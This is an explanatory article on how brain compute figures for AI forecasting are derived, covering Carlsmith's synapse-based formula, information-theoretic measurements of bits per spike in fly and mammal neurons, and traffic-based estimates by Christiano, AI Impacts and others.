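# Measured information rates of neurons and brain-based compute estimates for AI forecasting

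## How a compute figure for the brain is calculated

A brain compute figure is an estimate of how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough for a computer to perform the tasks a human brain performs, given the right software. Forecasters of artificial intelligence have relied on such figures for decades. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page by AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence for AI forecasts, lists estimates from 1e12 to 1e28 operations per second. (The notation 1e12 means a 1 followed by twelve zeros. One step in the exponent is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten.) AI Impacts warns that some of the entries do not look credible. The most common kind of estimate multiplies a few quantities, most of which neuroscientists can measure at least roughly.

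Interest in the brain's computing power goes back to attempts to predict when machines would catch up with people. The method was to estimate how much computing a brain does, extend the trend in the price of computers, and read off the date. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this several times. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation in the *SingularityisNear Appendix* (2005). He put the brain at 1e16 calculations per second and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much capacity around 2023.

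Both men knew the obvious objection that hardware does nothing without software. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, restated the objection for machine learning, where training produces the software by running a system many times. One image classifier in his report needs about 1e10 operations to label a picture and took about 1e19, a billion times more, to train. The compute needed to train a system therefore depends partly on the compute needed to run it, so a brain compute figure can serve as one input to a forecast of when people could afford to train human-level systems. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, wanted the report for this reason. Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for it.

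### Neurons, synapses, bits and FLOPs

The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and about as many cells of other kinds. A typical neuron has a cell body, a tree of dendrites that receive signals from other neurons, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain a voltage difference between its inside and outside. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon. A neuron fires either a full spike or none. A series of spikes from one neuron is called a spike train.

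The axon splits into branches, each ending at a synapse, the junction with another cell. A spike that arrives there can trigger the release of chemicals, which cross a narrow gap and open channels in the receiving neuron, slightly raising or lowering its voltage. The size of this effect is the synapse's strength, often called its weight. Some synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. Strengths change with experience, and many neuroscientists think the brain stores what it has learned mainly in them. An average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses.

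A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Bits can measure both the information a spike train carries and the information needed to record the strength of a synapse. A synapse with two equally common strengths would hold one bit, and a synapse with 32 equally common strengths would hold five.

A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. Carlsmith cites the V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performs up to 1e14 FLOP/s, and the supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion and performs about 4e17 FLOP/s. A brain compute figure in FLOP/s assumes only that enough FLOPs, in the right arrangement, could turn the same inputs into the same outputs as the brain does,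 even if the brain does nothing resembling floating point arithmetic.

### The standard formula

The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event. The usual method is to count these events and put a price on each:

brain compute figure = number of synapses × average firing rate × FLOPs per synaptic event

The product of synapses and firing rate gives the number of synaptic events per second. (Strictly, the average should run over synapses and not over neurons, because a busy neuron with many outgoing synapses causes more events than a busy neuron with few.)

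The simplest estimate counts one FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse. The spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can represent this with one addition. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike is either present or absent. Artificial neural networks use two FLOPs per input because they multiply each input by a strength before adding it, but an input in those networks corresponds more closely to a firing rate than to a single spike, and it takes several spikes to express a rate.

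Modeling a spike's effect at a synapse may take more than one FLOP. The voltage at a real synapse changes over some milliseconds as channels open and then close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allotted 40 FLOPs per event to reproduce that curve. Release of the chemicals is also random. A spike succeeds less than 10% of the time at some synapses and more than 90% of the time at others. Carlsmith doubts that imitating this randomness takes much compute. He sets his upper value at 100 FLOPs, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves room for things he may have missed.

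His other inputs are 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spike per second, a rate lower than most earlier authors assumed and one that he bases mainly on how much energy the brain has to spend. The two ends of the range are then:

- Low: 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s
- High: 1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOPs = 1e17 FLOP/s

| What researchers measure | Term of the formula | Carlsmith's value |
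|---|---|---|
| Synapses in brain tissue, under an electron microscope | Number of synapses | 1e14 to 1e15 |
| Spikes per neuron per second, from recordings and from energy use | Average firing rate | 0.1 to 1 per second |
| The effect of one spike on the receiving neuron, and its course in time | FLOPs per synaptic event | 1 to 100 |
| How many strengths of a synapse one can tell apart | Precision of each FLOP | 8 bits (a guess) |
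| How exactly the timing of spikes matters | Whether to count events or time steps | Events |

The range covers four orders of magnitude. One comes from uncertainty about the number of synapses, which are hard to count because they are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across and begin to decay soon after death. Another comes from uncertainty about the firing rate. The remaining two come from the FLOPs per event, the least empirical of the three terms. Experiments can show what happens at a synapse, but nobody can tell how much of it a computer model can safely ignore unless they know what the circuit is for.

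The largest assumption, implicit in the bottom row of the table, is that a synapse needs no computation while no spike arrives. This follows from counting events. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, often once per millisecond. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, 1,000 steps per second and one FLOP per step, the total is 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, a thousand times more than the same synapses would need at one spike per second. Shorter time steps raise it further. Carlsmith favors counting events, arguing that a synapse whose strength is not changing has nothing to compute between spikes. Some of the experts he consulted use time steps by default.

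### What the formula leaves out

A working model also has to determine when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons, but a typical synapse receives a spike once a second or less, while a model might check each neuron every millisecond, so the two factors roughly cancel. Some authors treat the neuron computation as negligible, but Carlsmith estimates it separately. A very simple artificial unit updated every 10 milliseconds takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. A model by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many observed firing patterns takes about 10,000, and the classic Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the flow of different ions through the membrane, take about a million. For 1e11 neurons, this comes to between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s, the same range as for synapses. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Carlsmith started from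 the synapse estimate and states that his low and high values are neither principled nor fully independent.

The compute used for learning is harder to estimate, since neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side of it take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run them. Some changes, such as the growth of new synapses, are so slow that they would add very little compute. Carlsmith also allows up to 100 FLOPs per event for learning.

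The brain also signals without ordinary synapses, through chemicals that diffuse across whole regions, direct electrical contacts between cells, and the activity of non-neuronal cells. Carlsmith's best guess is that these signals add little to the total, because each is slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant than spikes. He also defers to computational neuroscientists, who emphasize spikes, but concedes that this emphasis may partly reflect old assumptions and the limits of their instruments.

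### How much weight the range will bear

Carlsmith gives better than even odds that a computer with 1e15 FLOP/s could match the brain's performance if it had the right software, and puts the chance that it would need more than 1e21 FLOP/s at under 10%. These probabilities are degrees of belief, based on calculations he describes as back-of-the-envelope. He did not choose his experts as a representative sample, and he suspects that the way he found them favoured people who lean towards low figures.

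There are serious arguments for figures above and below Carlsmith's range. If the branches of a neuron's dendrites perform elaborate computations, or if the molecular machinery inside synapses matters, 1e17 could be far too low. One attempt to copy a detailed model of a single neuron with an artificial network would imply about 1e21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. Carlsmith gives somewhat more weight to the arguments for lower numbers. For example, recordings suggest that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons may reflect only about ten independent variables, in which case modelling every neuron would involve a lot of redundant computation.

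He also applies the method to a machine whose capacity is known. A V100 chip has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times a second. An engineer who did not understand the chip and allowed one FLOP per transistor per tick would conclude that imitating it takes 2e19 FLOP/s. Its actual capacity is about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 200,000. The example shows that an accurate count of parts can give a badly wrong figure. It does not show that the brain estimates are too high by a similar factor, since nobody knows whether a synapse is more like a transistor or an arithmetic unit.

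In an appendix, Carlsmith gives probabilities for a narrower question: how many FLOP/s would it take to run a model that performs the brain's tasks and has one unit for each neuron and one connection for each synapse, playing roughly the same roles? He puts about 15% on less than 1e13, 30% on 1e13 to 1e15, 30% on 1e15 to 1e17, 20% on 1e17 to 1e21, and 5% on higher values. His median is around 1e15. The answer could be lower without the requirement to copy every neuron, and he thinks it very plausible that this requirement is overkill.

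### Enough, minimum and equivalent

Carlsmith explains what his figure means with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. The river already has one bridge. If it is brick, you can count its bricks, and if it is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. If the answer is 100,000, you know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you don't know the minimum, because you have studied one bridge and not the theory of efficient bridges.

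A brain compute figure estimates how much compute is enough to match the brain's performance. The minimum could be much lower, since evolution had to build the brain from unreliable parts and could not start over. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, the amount that is enough for those tasks is close to the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

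The number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain is undefined until someone specifies what the computer must do, just as the number of bricks equivalent to a steel bridge depends on what the bricks must do. "Equivalent" could mean the least computing needed to perform the same tasks by any method, by a method that resembles the brain's, or by a method that engineers could realistically discover, and these numbers could be very different. The answer also depends heavily on which tasks one has in mind. A person who multiplies two long numbers in their head uses an enormous number of spikes to do what a computer does in a single FLOP. Carlsmith concludes that no single figure is the brain's FLOP/s equivalent.

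A computer with enough FLOP/s also needs enough memory and the ability to move data quickly. Ten V100s would supply 1e15 FLOP/s, but storing the brain's synapses at one byte each would fill the on-chip memory of roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s.

### Why earlier estimates differ

Some of the older figures come from a different method. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, began with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He assumed it performs about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, which makes 1e9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he arrived at 1e14 instructions per second. The result depends on the scaling method. In an earlier version, which he describes in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he scaled by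 number of neurons instead of size and got 1e13. Carlsmith points out that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can adapt to changes in light and anticipate where a moving object will be.

Other researchers asked how much compute it would take to simulate a brain at a chosen level of detail. In a 2008 roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons, 1e18 for a network of individual spiking neurons, and 1e43 for the behaviour of single molecules. The 1e18 looks like a slip, because their own inputs, 1e15 connections with 10 FLOPs each at 1,000 steps a second, multiply to 1e19. The largest estimates on the AI Impacts list come from similar proposals to count proteins or the microtubules inside cells as computing elements. These estimates depend on what the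 author decided to count, so better measurements of neurons would not resolve the differences.

The estimates that use the standard formula are much closer together. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 calculations per second. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. Carlsmith's literature review includes two more, by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle in 1989 and the physicist Max Tegmark in 2017. He found that the spread among such estimates comes mainly from the assumed synapse counts and firing rates. To check this, the last column below recalculates each figure at one event per synapse per second, the top of Carlsmith's range.

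| Estimate | Synapses | Events per synapse per second | Operations per event | Result | Result at 1 event per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 1e15 | 1 | 1 | 1e15 | 1e15 |
| Merkle | 1e15 | 10 | 1 | 1e16 | 1e15 |
| Kurzweil | 1e14 | 200 | 1 | 2e16 | 1e14 |
| Bostrom | 5e14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5e17 (he rounds to 1e17) | 2.5e15 |

The highest of the four original estimates is 250 times the lowest. If all four use the same firing rate, the highest is 25 times the lowest, and three of them are within a factor of three of one another. This is some evidence that the estimates rest on the same calculation, but it doesn't show that the calculation is right. Carlsmith notes that if the basic approach is wrong, none of these estimates is a good guide.

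The rest of the gap comes partly from synapse counts and partly from Bostrom's factor of 5. That factor is a number of bits, which is odd in a count of operations, and he treats each bit as one operation without arguing for the conversion. He also offers it only as a plausible value ("say, 5 bits"). Experimenters can measure how many bits a spike carries.

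## Measuring bits per spike in a fly's motion neuron

When Bostrom made his estimate in 1998, physicists and neuroscientists were already measuring bits per spike, most thoroughly in a blowfly neuron called H1. H1 responds to horizontal motion across the whole visual field, firing more when the scene moves inward and less when it moves outward. Vertical motion has no effect on it. The fly uses signals like H1's to correct its flight. H1 is convenient to study because researchers can find it in every fly and record from it for many hours.

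In *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, Strong, Koberle and colleagues (1998) used H1 to introduce a way to measure information rates without a theory of what the neuron encodes. They found that H1 transmits up to 90 bits per second about what the fly sees, within a factor of two of the most its spike train could carry.

### Entropy, noise and information

The method rests on entropy, a measure that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to say which of its possible states a signal is in. If the states have probabilities p, the formula is

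entropy = −Σ p log2 p

where the sum runs over all the states. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has only 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result. As Tkačik and Bialek (2014), in *Information processing in living systems*, explain, Shannon showed that a few reasonable requirements leave this as the only possible measure. One of them is that the information from independent questions should add up.

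The entropy of a spike train measures how much it varies, but a neuron's output can vary for two reasons. The stimulus may be changing, or the neuron may respond differently to the same stimulus. An experimenter can separate the two by showing one stimulus many times. Whatever variation remains across the repeats is noise, and its entropy is the noise entropy. The information rate is then

information rate = total entropy rate − noise entropy rate

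If a neuron responds identically to every repeat of the stimulus, its noise entropy is zero and all its entropy is information. If it does not respond to the stimulus, its spike train varies as much across repeats as at any other time, so its noise entropy equals its total entropy and the spike train carries no information about the stimulus. Neuroscientists call this the direct method because it compares spike trains with one another and doesn't require a description of the stimulus.

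### From spikes to words

Strong and colleagues immobilised a fly about 13 cm from a screen. The screen displayed vertical stripes, randomly dark or light, that moved left and right in a random walk with a new step every 2 milliseconds. An electrode near H1 recorded the spikes. The analysis went as follows:

1. Cut the recording into bins of 3 milliseconds. Write 1 for a bin with a spike and 0 for a bin without one.
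2. Group neighbouring bins into words. A window of 30 milliseconds gives a word of ten digits, such as 0010000100, which stands for spikes in the third and eighth bins.
3. Count how often each word occurs while the motion keeps changing, and compute the entropy of the words. This is the total entropy.
4. Repeat one stretch of motion many times. Choose a moment in it, collect the word that begins at that moment on each repeat, and compute the entropy of the collection. Do this for every moment and take the average. This is the noise entropy.
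5. Divide both entropies by the length of the window to get bits per second, and subtract.

Word length matters because spikes are not independent. For example, a neuron cannot fire again immediately after a spike, so some bins are partly predictable from their neighbours. Short words don't capture these regularities, so they make the entropy per second look too high. Strong and colleagues therefore plotted entropy per second against the inverse of word length, found a straight line, and extended it to infinitely long words.

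### Correcting for limited data

Long words are hard to sample adequately. At about 40 spikes per second and 3-millisecond bins, a 100-millisecond window could have up to 17.8 bits of entropy, which corresponds to about 200,000 words that occur with appreciable probability. Seeing each of them even once would take more than three hours of recording.

Entropy estimates tend to be too low when there is too little data. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice and estimates its entropy from the result. Half the time the tosses match and the estimate is 0 bits, and the other half it is 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, but the true entropy is 1 bit. This bias can make the information rate too high or too low. The noise entropy is usually harder to estimate than the total entropy because it depends on a limited number of repeats. If the noise entropy is underestimated by more than the total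 entropy, the information rate comes out too high.

Strong and colleagues corrected this error by computing the entropy from the whole recording and then from smaller and smaller fractions of it. The error shrank predictably as the data grew, so they could fit a curve and estimate the entropy for an infinite recording. For 30-millisecond words the correction was less than a thousandth.

They also used a method from the physicist S. K. Ma to check when to stop trusting the fit. If all words are equally likely, the chance that two randomly chosen words match is one divided by the number of words, so counting matches shows how many words there are. Otherwise, the same count gives a lower bound on the entropy. With windows longer than about 100 milliseconds, the ordinary estimate fell below this bound, so it must have been too low. The extrapolation used only shorter windows, where the estimate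 and the bound were never more than 10–15% apart.

Nemenman, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck (2004), in a paper also titled *Entropy and information in neural spike trains*, extended Ma's idea into a general estimator. The reasoning resembles the birthday problem. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, so one can estimate the number of days in a year by counting shared birthdays in a small crowd. On artificial spike trains with known entropy, the older extrapolation needed about 10,000 samples, while the new estimator was right within its error bars after about 100. On recordings from H1, with 196 repeats, the two methods agreed wherever the older one was reliable.

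### How much H1 transmits

At a resolution of 3 milliseconds, Strong and colleagues measured a total entropy of 157 ± 3 bits per second and an information rate of 78 ± 5 bits per second. The noise entropy was therefore about 79 bits per second, so about half of the total entropy was information about the stimulus. The information rate comes to 1.8 ± 0.1 bits per spike, which implies a firing rate of about 43 spikes per second.

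At 78 bits per second, H1 supplies enough information to answer one yes-or-no question about the motion every 13 milliseconds. A fly takes about 30 milliseconds to react to what it sees. In that time H1 supplies about 2.3 bits, enough to tell five equally likely motions apart.

The result depends on the width of the bins. Strong and colleagues repeated the analysis with bins from 800 milliseconds, which typically contain thirty spikes, down to 2 milliseconds. As the bins narrowed, the entropy rate rose by a factor of about 40, and the information rate rose roughly in proportion. The highest information rate, 90 bits per second, is about 2.1 bits per spike at the same firing rate. This result does not establish whether other neurons use timing this fine.

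Other measurements of H1 gave similar values. Schneidman, Brenner and colleagues (2000), in *Universality and individuality in a neural code*, showed nine flies the same 40-second movie, 90 times each. The information rate ranged from about 50 to 150 bits per second across flies, but the firing rate varied with it, so the information per spike was nearly constant at 2.39 ± 0.24 bits. *Symbols and synergy in a neural code* reports 75 bits per second at 37 spikes per second, or about 2 bits per spike. A spike considered alone carried 1.53 bits in that experiment, so some of the information came from patterns of several spikes.

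### The most that a spike can carry

Information cannot exceed total entropy, which has a limit that depends on the firing rate and the bin width. Entropy is highest when spikes occur independently of one another. If H1 fires 40 spikes per second, a 3-millisecond bin contains a spike 12% of the time and has an entropy of 0.53 bits. With 333 bins per second, the limit is about 176 bits per second, or 4.4 bits per spike.

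If spikes are rare compared with bins, the calculation reduces to a short formula:

maximum bits per spike = log2(e / (firing rate × bin width))

where e is the constant 2.718. For H1 it gives log2(2.718 / 0.12), or 4.5 bits, close to the exact answer. H1's actual entropy was about 3.6 bits per spike and its information 1.8 bits, so it transmitted some 40% of the ceiling.

The limit on bits per spike is much higher for a neuron that rarely fires. *Information through a Spiking Neuron* (Stevens and Zador, 1995) calculates that at 1 spike per second and a resolution of 1 millisecond, the limit is log2(2.718 / 0.001), or 11.4 bits per spike. Specifying which of the thousand 1-millisecond bins in a second contains a spike takes about 10 bits. The remaining 1.4 bits arise because the wait for the next spike can also be longer than a second.

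Halving the width of the bins raises the ceiling by 1 bit per spike, and so does halving the firing rate. But a neuron that fires more slowly can send fewer bits per second. At 0.1 spikes per second, the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the human brain, the ceiling is 14.7 bits per spike, or 1.5 bits per second.

With bins of 1 millisecond, the formula gives a ceiling of 4.8 bits per spike at Bostrom's 100 signals per second, just under the 5 bits he assumed. A neuron reaches that ceiling only if it has no noise. If half were lost to noise, as in H1, the figure would be about 2.4 bits, which would lower his estimate of the brain's compute by only a factor of two.

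### Other neurons

A neuron could reach the ceiling only if it timed every spike with perfect reliability to the millisecond. Measurements from mammals show how close real neurons come.

The thalamus is a relay between the eye and the visual cortex. Reinagel and Reid (2000), in *Temporal Coding of Visual Information in the Thalamus*, applied the direct method to it in anaesthetised cats. They showed the cats a screen that changed brightness at random every 7.8 milliseconds, and mixed 128 repeats of one 8-second sample with 32 samples that appeared only once. The 11 cells they analysed transmitted 15 to 102 bits per second and 3.6 ± 0.6 bits per spike. About 53% of the entropy was information, almost the same share as in H1.

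Strong and colleagues also applied their method to existing recordings of a motion-sensitive cell in a monkey's visual cortex. From three minutes of data, they found about 2 bits per spike at a resolution of 5 milliseconds. That is much less evidence than they had for H1, but it supports their argument that the fly cell is a reasonable guide to cortical cells. H1, like cells in the primary visual cortex of monkeys and cats, sits four layers back from the light receptors and receives input from thousands of synapses.

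The highest value, 6.3 bits per spike, comes from Stevens and Zador, who injected a varying current into the cell bodies of neurons in slices of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. This was the maximum in pilot experiments that they had not published separately, and they do not give the time resolution, which can easily change such a figure by a bit or more. The current also bypassed the synapses, which often fail to transmit a spike, so a neuron in a living brain would probably be less reliable.

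| Neuron | Input | Bin width | Bits per spike | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly H1 | Moving stripes | 3 ms | 1.8 | Strong and colleagues |
| Fly H1, nine flies | Moving stripes | 2 ms | 2.4 | Schneidman and colleagues |
| Cat thalamus, 11 cells | Flickering screen | 1 ms | 3.6 | Reinagel and Reid |
| Monkey visual cortex | Visual motion | 5 ms | About 2 | Strong and colleagues |
| Hippocampus, in slices | Injected current | Not stated | Up to 6.3 | Stevens and Zador |

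These values fit the summary in *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing* (2001) that sensory neurons transmit 2 to 5 bits per spike and use roughly half of their capacity. *Information Theory and Cognition*, a 2018 review, cites a calculated capacity of 15 to 50 bits per second for a spiking neuron, assuming that the intervals between spikes follow a particular distribution. H1 and some of the thalamic cells exceeded this range in experiments, so it cannot apply to every neuron.

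Neurons in the cortex fire much less often than H1, so by the ceiling formula each of their spikes could carry more information, but the evidence is mixed. Thalamic cells pass on only some of the spikes they receive from the retina, and according to *Spike Timing and Information Transmission*, the relayed spikes carry more visual information each. *The Natural Variation of a Neural Code* compares H1 in two families of flies. Blowflies transmitted 20% more information than flesh flies but fired about 45% more spikes, so each spike carried roughly 17% less. But bits per spike barely changed with firing rate among the nine flies that Schneidman and colleagues tested, or among the cats' thalamic cells. The evidence doesn't justify assuming that a cortical neuron firing once a second transmits close to 11 bits per spike.

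### Testing the method

An older technique, which reconstructs the stimulus from the spikes and measures how good the reconstruction is, partially checks the direct method. It gives a lower bound on the information rate, because processing a signal can lose information about the stimulus but never add any. *Coding efficiency and information rates in sensory neurons* used it and found that several sensory neurons were within a factor of two of the limit set by their entropy, in line with the direct method. *Temporal Encoding in a Nervous System* lists comparisons of the two techniques in the retina of salamanders, guinea pigs and cats, and in the brains of monkeys, electric fish and flies. In simulations by Stevens and Zador, the techniques nearly agreed at low firing rates, but the reconstruction bound was well below the direct estimate at high ones.

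Both techniques measure the information rate only for the stimuli used. If Strong and colleagues had moved their stripes only up and down, they would have measured zero bits per second from H1. Reinagel and Reid reported a highest rate about ten times what earlier studies of the thalamus had found. They attribute the difference partly to cruder approximations in the older work and partly to their own stimulus, which may have evoked stronger responses from the cells.

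A laboratory screen also reproduces a fly's natural surroundings poorly. Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues (2008), in *Neural Coding of Natural Stimuli*, used a motor to turn a fly outdoors along paths modelled on real flights. Each light receptor caught up to about a million photons per second, compared with 50,000 in the original experiment. They describe a difference of 3 bits per second as 1–2% of the total, which implies a total of 150 to 300 bits per second, two to four times the laboratory figure. Some of the increase comes from their much finer time bins, 0.2 milliseconds wide.

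The method requires repeating the same input. An experimenter can replay a movie to the eye but cannot replay the input to the prefrontal cortex, so nearly all the measurements come from sensory neurons. It is unknown whether these neurons are typical of the brain. *Estimating the Information Extracted by a Single Spiking Neuron* (2017) adds that the amount of information a neuron transmits depends on the background activity of the surrounding network and on chemicals such as dopamine, both of which differ between a brain slice, an anaesthetised animal and an alert one.

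The direct method also counts any variation across repeats as noise, whatever its cause, so it tends to underestimate what a neuron transmits. During the outdoor recordings, clouds drifted across the sun, and some of H1's spikes came earlier on the brighter trials. These shifts counted as noise, although the cell was responding to a real change in the light. Recording errors also lower the estimate. Reinagel and Reid rejected 13 of the 27 cells they recorded because they could not separate those cells' spikes cleanly enough from other signals. They calculated that 2% false spikes would have lowered their information estimate by 2.8%.

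The calculation assumes an ideal observer who knows exactly how this particular neuron responds, so the animal may get much less information from the spikes than they contain. Schneidman and colleagues found that an observer who knew only the average code of their nine flies could extract 64 bits per second from H1 instead of 92. According to a survey by Zheng and Meister, summarised in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), human typing, movement, perception and memory all run at about 10 bits per second, a fraction of the rate in one fly neuron.

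The information rates of separate neurons do not simply add up. Neighbouring cells often respond to the same part of a scene, so their spikes repeat some of the same information, but a group of cells can also convey something that no single member does. It is hard to tell with the direct method which effect is larger, because the number of possible words grows enormously with each added cell. *Estimating the amount of information conveyed by a population of neurons* (2011) avoids this problem by breaking spike trains down into frequencies and estimating the entropy at each one. The experiment used eight cells in the thalamus of a monkey, split into two groups. The eight cells together carried less information than the sum of the two groups when only frequencies below about 30 cycles per second were counted, but more when higher frequencies were included. Multiplying a per-neuron rate by a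 number of neurons could therefore overestimate or underestimate the total.

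## The brain's internal traffic as a guide to its compute

Multiplying the number of neurons by the most information that each one's spikes could carry gives a ceiling on the brain's internal traffic, though multiplying it by one neuron's information rate doesn't give the brain's total. Several researchers have treated that traffic as evidence about compute, an approach Carlsmith calls the communication method. It is attractive because spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance messages and are fairly easy to count, whereas nobody knows in detail which operations the brain performs. Carlsmith had not vetted the resulting figures and put little weight on them, but he thought the approach worth pursuing.

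### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, worked out the simplest version in conversations with Carlsmith, which Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* summarises. Suppose that a neuron fires about once a second and that the timing of a spike matters to the nearest millisecond, so that each spike carries about 10 bits. For the whole brain:

1e11 neurons × 1 spike per second × 10 bits = 1e12 bits per second

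This is about 1e11 bytes per second. Christiano treats it as traffic over short distances, within which each neuron can reach about 10 million others. He estimates 1e9 bytes per second for traffic across the brain. About 1e8 axons run through the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, and they make up a significant fraction of the total length of all axons. At 10 bits per second each, they carry 1.25e8 bytes per second, an eighth of his long-distance estimate.

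Ten bits per spike is close to the maximum for a neuron without noise. At 2 bits per spike, about what H1 transmits, the short-distance traffic would be 2.5e10 bytes per second. The 10-bit estimate is still better for copying a brain spike by spike, because the computer would have to send the time of every spike, whether or not that time is informative. The assumed timing precision has little effect on the estimate. If spikes mattered to the nearest microsecond, a thousand times finer, each would carry 20 bits instead of 10.

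### From traffic to FLOP/s

Christiano compared these numbers with the V100, a 2017 graphics processor that Carlsmith also uses for comparison. A V100 moves about 1e12 bytes per second to and from its own memory, ten times the brain's short-distance traffic. It can exchange 3e11 bytes per second with other chips, 300 times the brain's long-distance traffic. Christiano reasons that if two computers are comparable in one respect and you can't measure the others, your median guess should be that they are comparable in those too. The V100 performs 1e14 FLOP/s, so by this reasoning the brain's capacity would be about that or less.

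Evolution, like chip designers, had to divide a limited budget of energy and space between communication and computation. Christiano thinks an even split is reasonable under a wide range of assumptions if the two complement each other. Half the budget probably provides at least half the benefit of communication, and moving half of the communication budget to computation would increase the computation budget by only 50%. A brain with 1e20 FLOP/s of computing power and only 1e11 bytes per second of traffic would look badly designed, because it would have done better with more axons. Even if the brain were that lopsided, a computer with much more bandwidth might match its performance with fewer FLOP/s.

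The method's weakness is that its answer depends on which feature one compares. Carlsmith notes that the V100 uses 300 watts, while the brain uses 20. Matching the brain's memory takes 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, so the same reasoning applied to memory gives 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s instead of 1e14.

The estimate also depends on which chip the brain is compared with. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, at about 1e15 FLOP/s. Nvidia's specification gives it a memory bandwidth of about 3.4e12 bytes per second, some 34 times the brain's short-distance traffic. Applied to this chip, Christiano's argument would put the brain's capacity at 1e15 FLOP/s or less, ten times the earlier bound. The estimates vary less if the brain is assumed to perform as many FLOPs per byte as the chip. A V100 performs 100 FLOPs for each byte it can move to or from memory,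 and an H100 about 300. At the brain's 1e11 bytes per second, these ratios imply 1e13 and 3e13 FLOP/s. Christiano anticipated the problem, noting that traditional processors did much less computation per byte than graphics chips do, so their ratio would give a very low figure for the brain.

### Counting traffic at the synapses

Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, proposed a measure that avoids bits altogether. Traversed edges per second, or TEPS, is a benchmark for supercomputers. The machine receives a huge random network of points joined by links, called edges, and has to follow the links outward from a starting point until it has covered the network. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats neurons as the points, synapses as the edges, and the arrival of a spike as one crossing:

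1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS

The fastest machine on the benchmark in 2014, the Sequoia supercomputer, reached 2.3e13 TEPS, near the bottom of this range. To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts examined eight supercomputers and found roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts' estimate is less independent of earlier estimates of the brain's compute than it looks, though AI Impacts offers it as a relatively independent check. It multiplies synapses by firing rate, as the standard formula does, and changes only the conversion rate, using about 550 FLOPs per synaptic event where Carlsmith uses 1 to 100. The 550 figure comes from supercomputers. Engineers created the benchmark because these machines could calculate much faster than they could move data, so the ratio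 includes a lot of arithmetic capacity that sits idle when the machine works on networks. AI Impacts says it has not investigated whether the ratio in brains is similar.

The largest of the three estimates comes from *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots* (2012), in which Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas proposed recording a living brain with a tiny robot at every synapse and calculated how much data the robots would have to transmit. They multiplied 2.4e14 synapses by firing rates for three types of neuron, which range from 7.5 to 50 spikes per second in the cortex, and by the bits per spike at each rate. They also multiplied by 3.5, because an earlier study had found that the exact shape of the voltage pulse, as well as its timing, carries information. They estimated that 4.3e15 spikes arrive at synapses per second, and that the total data rate is 5.5e16 bits per second.

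| Estimate | What it counts | Number | Spikes per second | Bits per spike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Neurons | 1e11 | 1 | 10 | 1e12 bits/s |
| AI Impacts | Synapses | 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 | 0.1 to 2 | Not used | 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 events/s |
| Martins and colleagues | Synapses | 2.4e14 | About 18 | About 13 | 5.5e16 bits/s |

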